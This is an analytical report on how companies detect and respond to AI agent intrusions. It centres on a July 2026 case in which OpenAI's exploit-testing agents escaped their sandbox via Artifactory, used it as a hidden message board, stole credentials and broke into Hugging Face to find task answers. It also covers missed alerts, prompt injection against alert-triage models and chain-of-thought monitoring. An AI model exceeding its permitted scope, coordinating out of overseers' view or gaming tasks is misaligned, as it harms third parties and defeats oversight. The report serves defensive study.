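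More direct evidence tends to come from the attacker's side. Pasquini and colleagues note that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek and Hermes Agent in one campaign because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and settings files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that Symantec researchers deliberately collected similar evidence with a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service. An attacker who wanted free computing power sent an agent's work to the fake service, along with the agent's full instructions. The instructions described about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. They also showed that a language model was meant to choose the steps, so Symantec didn't need to infer this from timing or style. But the honeypot never ran the attacker's tools, so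 the instructions show what the agent was built to do, not whether it ever succeeded.

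## From alert to response: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Victims can seldom compare their evidence with the attacker's, but in this case both companies have published accounts of what happened on their networks and how their staff responded. Neither account is independent, although OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

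Stopping an intrusion takes several steps, and a company can fail at any of them. Suppose a hijacked invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details. The payments application has to record the change, and a detector has to raise an alert. Staff then have to recognise that the change is fraudulent and act, for example by freezing the next payment. Baselines and decoys mainly help with the alert. The July intrusion went as far as it did largely because of what happened after the alerts.

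### A search for the answers

According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. They exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks and broke into it.

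Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among these. OpenAI was dealing with its own agents straying from a task, like the assistant that altered the gym's booking system, while Hugging Face was dealing with an outside attacker's agents.

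### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice that something was wrong.

| Date | What staff or their tools noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones answer | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
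| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory had stopped working | Rebuilt Artifactory and fixed the flaws they had found |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls by accounts linked to Artifactory | Stopped the tests and began a full response |

The messages began in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for fetching packages, which also let them write files. Other agents found the notes and added their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board, so at least some staff knew about it more than six weeks before the intrusion.

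The detector correctly raised an alert on 27 June. Responders investigated and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the previous evening, though OpenAI does not say whether the responders knew this.

On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. After the alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a serious compromise. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the vulnerable paths. The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The responders had fixed specific flaws,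 but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and could still reach Artifactory.

The responders to the June alert had already identified the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about it or understand its significance at the time. The information had therefore not reached the people who could have connected it with the outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

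### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The fourth warning brought a much stronger response, but even then the agents had hours to continue. OpenAI gives these times, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen more credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account in Artifactory |
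| 17:34 | An agent solves the hacking task it was originally given |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs |

The stolen secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not say that agents interfered with the sensors. An intruder with such credentials might be able to, so a slow response could also weaken detection.

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop. The report does not break down how much of that time was spent investigating, reaching a decision or finding the right runs. Ghifiardi's gateway blocked a client within a third of a second of a decoy login, but it already had the client's identity. OpenAI says it is now developing a way to stop tests by type of task or agent, which suggests that its responders had no quick way to do this in July.

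Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July they found one more version still running.

### When hacking is the expected behaviour

OpenAI does not explain why its staff let the run continue in June. One plausible reason is that an ExploitGym agent is supposed to look for weaknesses, so a port sweep might have seemed like a sign that the test was working.

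Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of an accounts department's agent runs go badly wrong, and that a port sweep occurs in 90% of those runs but only 0.1% of the others. Detecting a sweep then multiplies the odds that a run goes badly wrong by 900, which raises the probability from 1% to about 90%. Now suppose that 1% of runs in a hacking test also go badly wrong, but that a sweep occurs in 90% of those runs and 60% of the others. Detecting a sweep in the test multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 1% to about 1.5%.

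A behavioural baseline might not have helped either. Agents had been writing files to Artifactory since at least 20 April and using it as a message board since May, so a baseline built from June's logs could have included both as normal activity.

Checking where the agents were acting would probably have been more useful. An agent in a hacking test has permission to attack its assigned target, but not the service that supplies its software or the network around it. That distinction doesn't depend on how common port sweeps are. The June responders could have made it, because they had traced the activity to Artifactory. They may have thought that an isolated network made the activity harmless, or that stopping the test would be too costly, but the report does not settle this.

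It would also be unfair to judge the responders only by the alert that turned out to matter. OpenAI does not say how many other port-sweep alerts its tests produced, or how many were harmless. If there were hundreds, stopping the run each time might have made the tests impossible. The decision still looks poor because the responders had found agents using a service in a way nobody had intended, which is better evidence of trouble than a port sweep alone.

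### How long Hugging Face took to notice

The intrusion reached Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, 11 July, when one of the company's servers first returned confidential settings to an agent, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday, 13 July, according to its timeline, which Dubach cites in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

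Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, 16 July, does not give the hour of detection, and neither do the published summaries of the later timeline cited here. Detection took less than 58 hours, because the last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC that Monday, after the security team had cut network access. The company wrote in the disclosure that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday or later, detection took at least 43 hours. It therefore probably took about two days, but this is an inference from the wording of one sentence.

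(Some accounts give other dates. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a blog post, says that Hugging Face contained the intrusion on 16 July, which is the date of the public statement.)

Two days was far too long. An agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on the Saturday. By 22:43, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a stolen credential had given the agents administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together). To prevent that, Hugging Face would have had to respond on a Saturday evening, within about six and a half hours of those first commands, or within 18 hours of the first leak of its settings.

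### Sorting alerts with a language model

Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts. The company says the model helped separate real signals from daily noise, and that correlating those signals revealed the compromise.

Correlation means looking for alerts that may have the same cause, often because they involve the same account or machine at around the same time. Suppose a data-processing server reads a file of passwords, its account then makes a request from an unfamiliar address, and an hour later the same account asks for a list of stored secrets. A software update might explain any one of these events, but the three together are harder to explain unless an ordinary update would also produce them all. Hugging Face does not say which signals it correlated in July or how many harmless groups of alerts its system produces.

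Summaries of the Hugging Face timeline disagree about why nobody acted sooner on the evidence of the attack. noze writes that several tools produced signals, but that nothing combined them during the attack and the alerts were rated too low in severity. Tech Trenches writes that the system did correlate the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. These might describe the same failure, if the system connected the events but rated the result too low to page anyone over the weekend. The system may also have correlated the signals late.

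Hugging Face says it has improved its alerting so that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes, on any day of the week. That would fix a weekend gap in paging, but it would help much less when an alert is given the wrong severity. Noze's account suggests that severity was at least part of the problem.

A language model that sorts alerts may read text written by an attacker. Tech Trenches cites two tests of text meant to deceive models. In 2025 the security company Check Point found malware containing an instruction to report the file as clean, but both models that Check Point tried ignored it. Researchers at Cloudflare later tested seven models with 18,400 requests and found that a small amount of deceptive text could deceive a model. With more than 1,000 inserted comments, some models detected threats about as well as before, because the repetition was itself suspicious.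 Neither test involved a system like Hugging Face's, but both suggest that a company should not let a model dismiss alerts without a second check.

### 17,600 actions

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's summary of what it recovered: about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Much of this evidence came from a server that belonged to another company's customer, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while fighting the intrusion, then matched them with its own.

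The total is therefore a poor measure of what Hugging Face's detectors could have picked up. The daily figures that noze reports include 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered the production systems. Another 7,677 took place on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute.

Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The searches produced mostly weak signals, although thousands of failures ought to make an intruder conspicuous, especially if many are refused requests from an account that is seldom refused. Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS, writes that each probe fell below the threshold for escalation. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, and he acknowledges that this gives him an interest in its conclusions.

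If Lee is right, lowering the threshold for single alerts would also have produced more false alarms, and counting weak signals by account or machine would be more promising. Elastic, which sells security software, similarly treats signs of an AI agent, such as repeating a command that has already worked, as context for other alerts in its analysis of the case. It prefers to alert on events that matter whoever causes them, such as a data-processing server collecting passwords. This is sensible advice, but Elastic used mock data to replay the intrusion, so the replay is not evidence that its product would have caught the real one.

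Logs can also contain evidence that investigators can't immediately read. The agents had encoded much of the data they sent out. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest in the same logs after reproducing the agents' encoding.

### Models that refused to investigate

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading language models hosted by other companies. This meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

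Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face says its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days, although it does not describe any comparison. As Tech Trenches points out, running models is Hugging Face's business. A company without suitable hardware or staff would find it much harder to switch during an incident.

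The refusals hampered the investigation, but they don't explain the delay in detection, because the log analysis came after detection. The same problem could affect detection at a company that uses a hosted model to sort its alerts. Such a company can test for it by giving the model logs from an old attack and checking whether it refuses to analyse them.

Even with a willing model, responders found the evidence hard to judge. Lee says they could not tell the agents' scattered test code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. That was probably the safe choice, but it shows how much work a response can take when responders cannot tell what they have found.

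### Two investigations of one incident

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had worked out that an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model the agent ran on. OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.

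On 20 July, while investigating the previous day's alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, but neither had worked out what happened on its own. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the address or recognised whose it was.

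OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity on OpenAI's own network and came six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. Without that activity, the connection might have taken longer to find.

Tech Trenches reports that after the incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had compromised a real organisation. Two of the three organisations had not noticed. Hugging Face's experience is a poor guide to how often companies detect such intrusions, because undetected intrusions seldom get a published timeline.

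### Accounts that too many things could use

At OpenAI, the shared Artifactory login made it harder to tell which agent had written a message and gave the agents a place to cooperate without breaking in. Removing the login in early July was sensible but not enough because, Willison reports, the second message board used a part of Artifactory that required no login.

The shared account at Hugging Face was a connector, a login that links several systems, and noze says that a configuration error had given it full administrator rights. An intruder who stole this one credential could reach several clusters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that once the agents could run commands, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials. It recommends narrower permissions, credentials that expire quickly, and closer monitoring of accounts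 meant for software.

These accounts are hard to monitor. A connector that normally reaches many systems has a broad baseline, so an intruder can do a lot with it before anything looks unusual.

A canary credential might have caught the agents, because they tested stolen logins and then shared them on the message board. A canary among the settings that leaked at 04:38 on the Saturday could have raised an alert many hours before the agents gained administrator access. Lee draws a similar lesson and recommends planting fake identities and credentials widely. But neither Hugging Face's statement nor OpenAI's report mentions any alert from a decoy, so the case doesn't show whether a canary would have worked. Someone would also have had to respond to the alert on a Saturday.

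### Whether software should act alone

Defenders may want to fully automate their response to agents that can take over a network in an evening. Tech Trenches describes a test of this approach, called OpenSec, in which language models responded to simulated incidents that included prompt injections. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also acted against harmless activity. GPT-5.2 took action to contain a threat in every episode, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%, and typically acted before it had gathered evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of episodes, with a false-positive rate of 45%.

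Newer models may do better, but a company that automated its response based on those figures could disrupt its own systems more often than an intruder would. A short, narrow block like Ghifiardi's is easier to justify, but the agents in the July intrusion shared credentials, so the block would have had to cover all of them.

### What OpenAI plans to change

In its report, OpenAI promises to monitor all its research systems to a common standard, covering accounts, networks and the tools that manage servers. It also promises more sensors on individual machines, "deception-based tripwires", and regular automated tests of the controls. The report does not describe the tripwires in detail or give any results from them.

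Where the decoys are placed will matter a great deal, because agents with permission to hack a target often open the decoys on it, as Golinelli and colleagues found. The use of a canary credential in Artifactory that no agent needs for its task would be much easier to interpret.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of models to monitor agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and the report gives no false-alarm rate. The page would also have come long after the alert of 27 June, which gave OpenAI two weeks' warning.

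The change that most directly addresses June's failure is a rule for responding to alerts. If the safety, security and research teams receive a page and cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Until now, staff seem to have needed a reason to stop a run. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

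The rule still depends on what counts as a false positive. The June responders traced the port sweep to a hacking test, and someone in their position might consider that a complete and innocent explanation. OpenAI is therefore right to add a separate list of behaviours that staff must escalate. The planned list includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which would have covered the message board even if everyone had agreed the port sweep was harmless.
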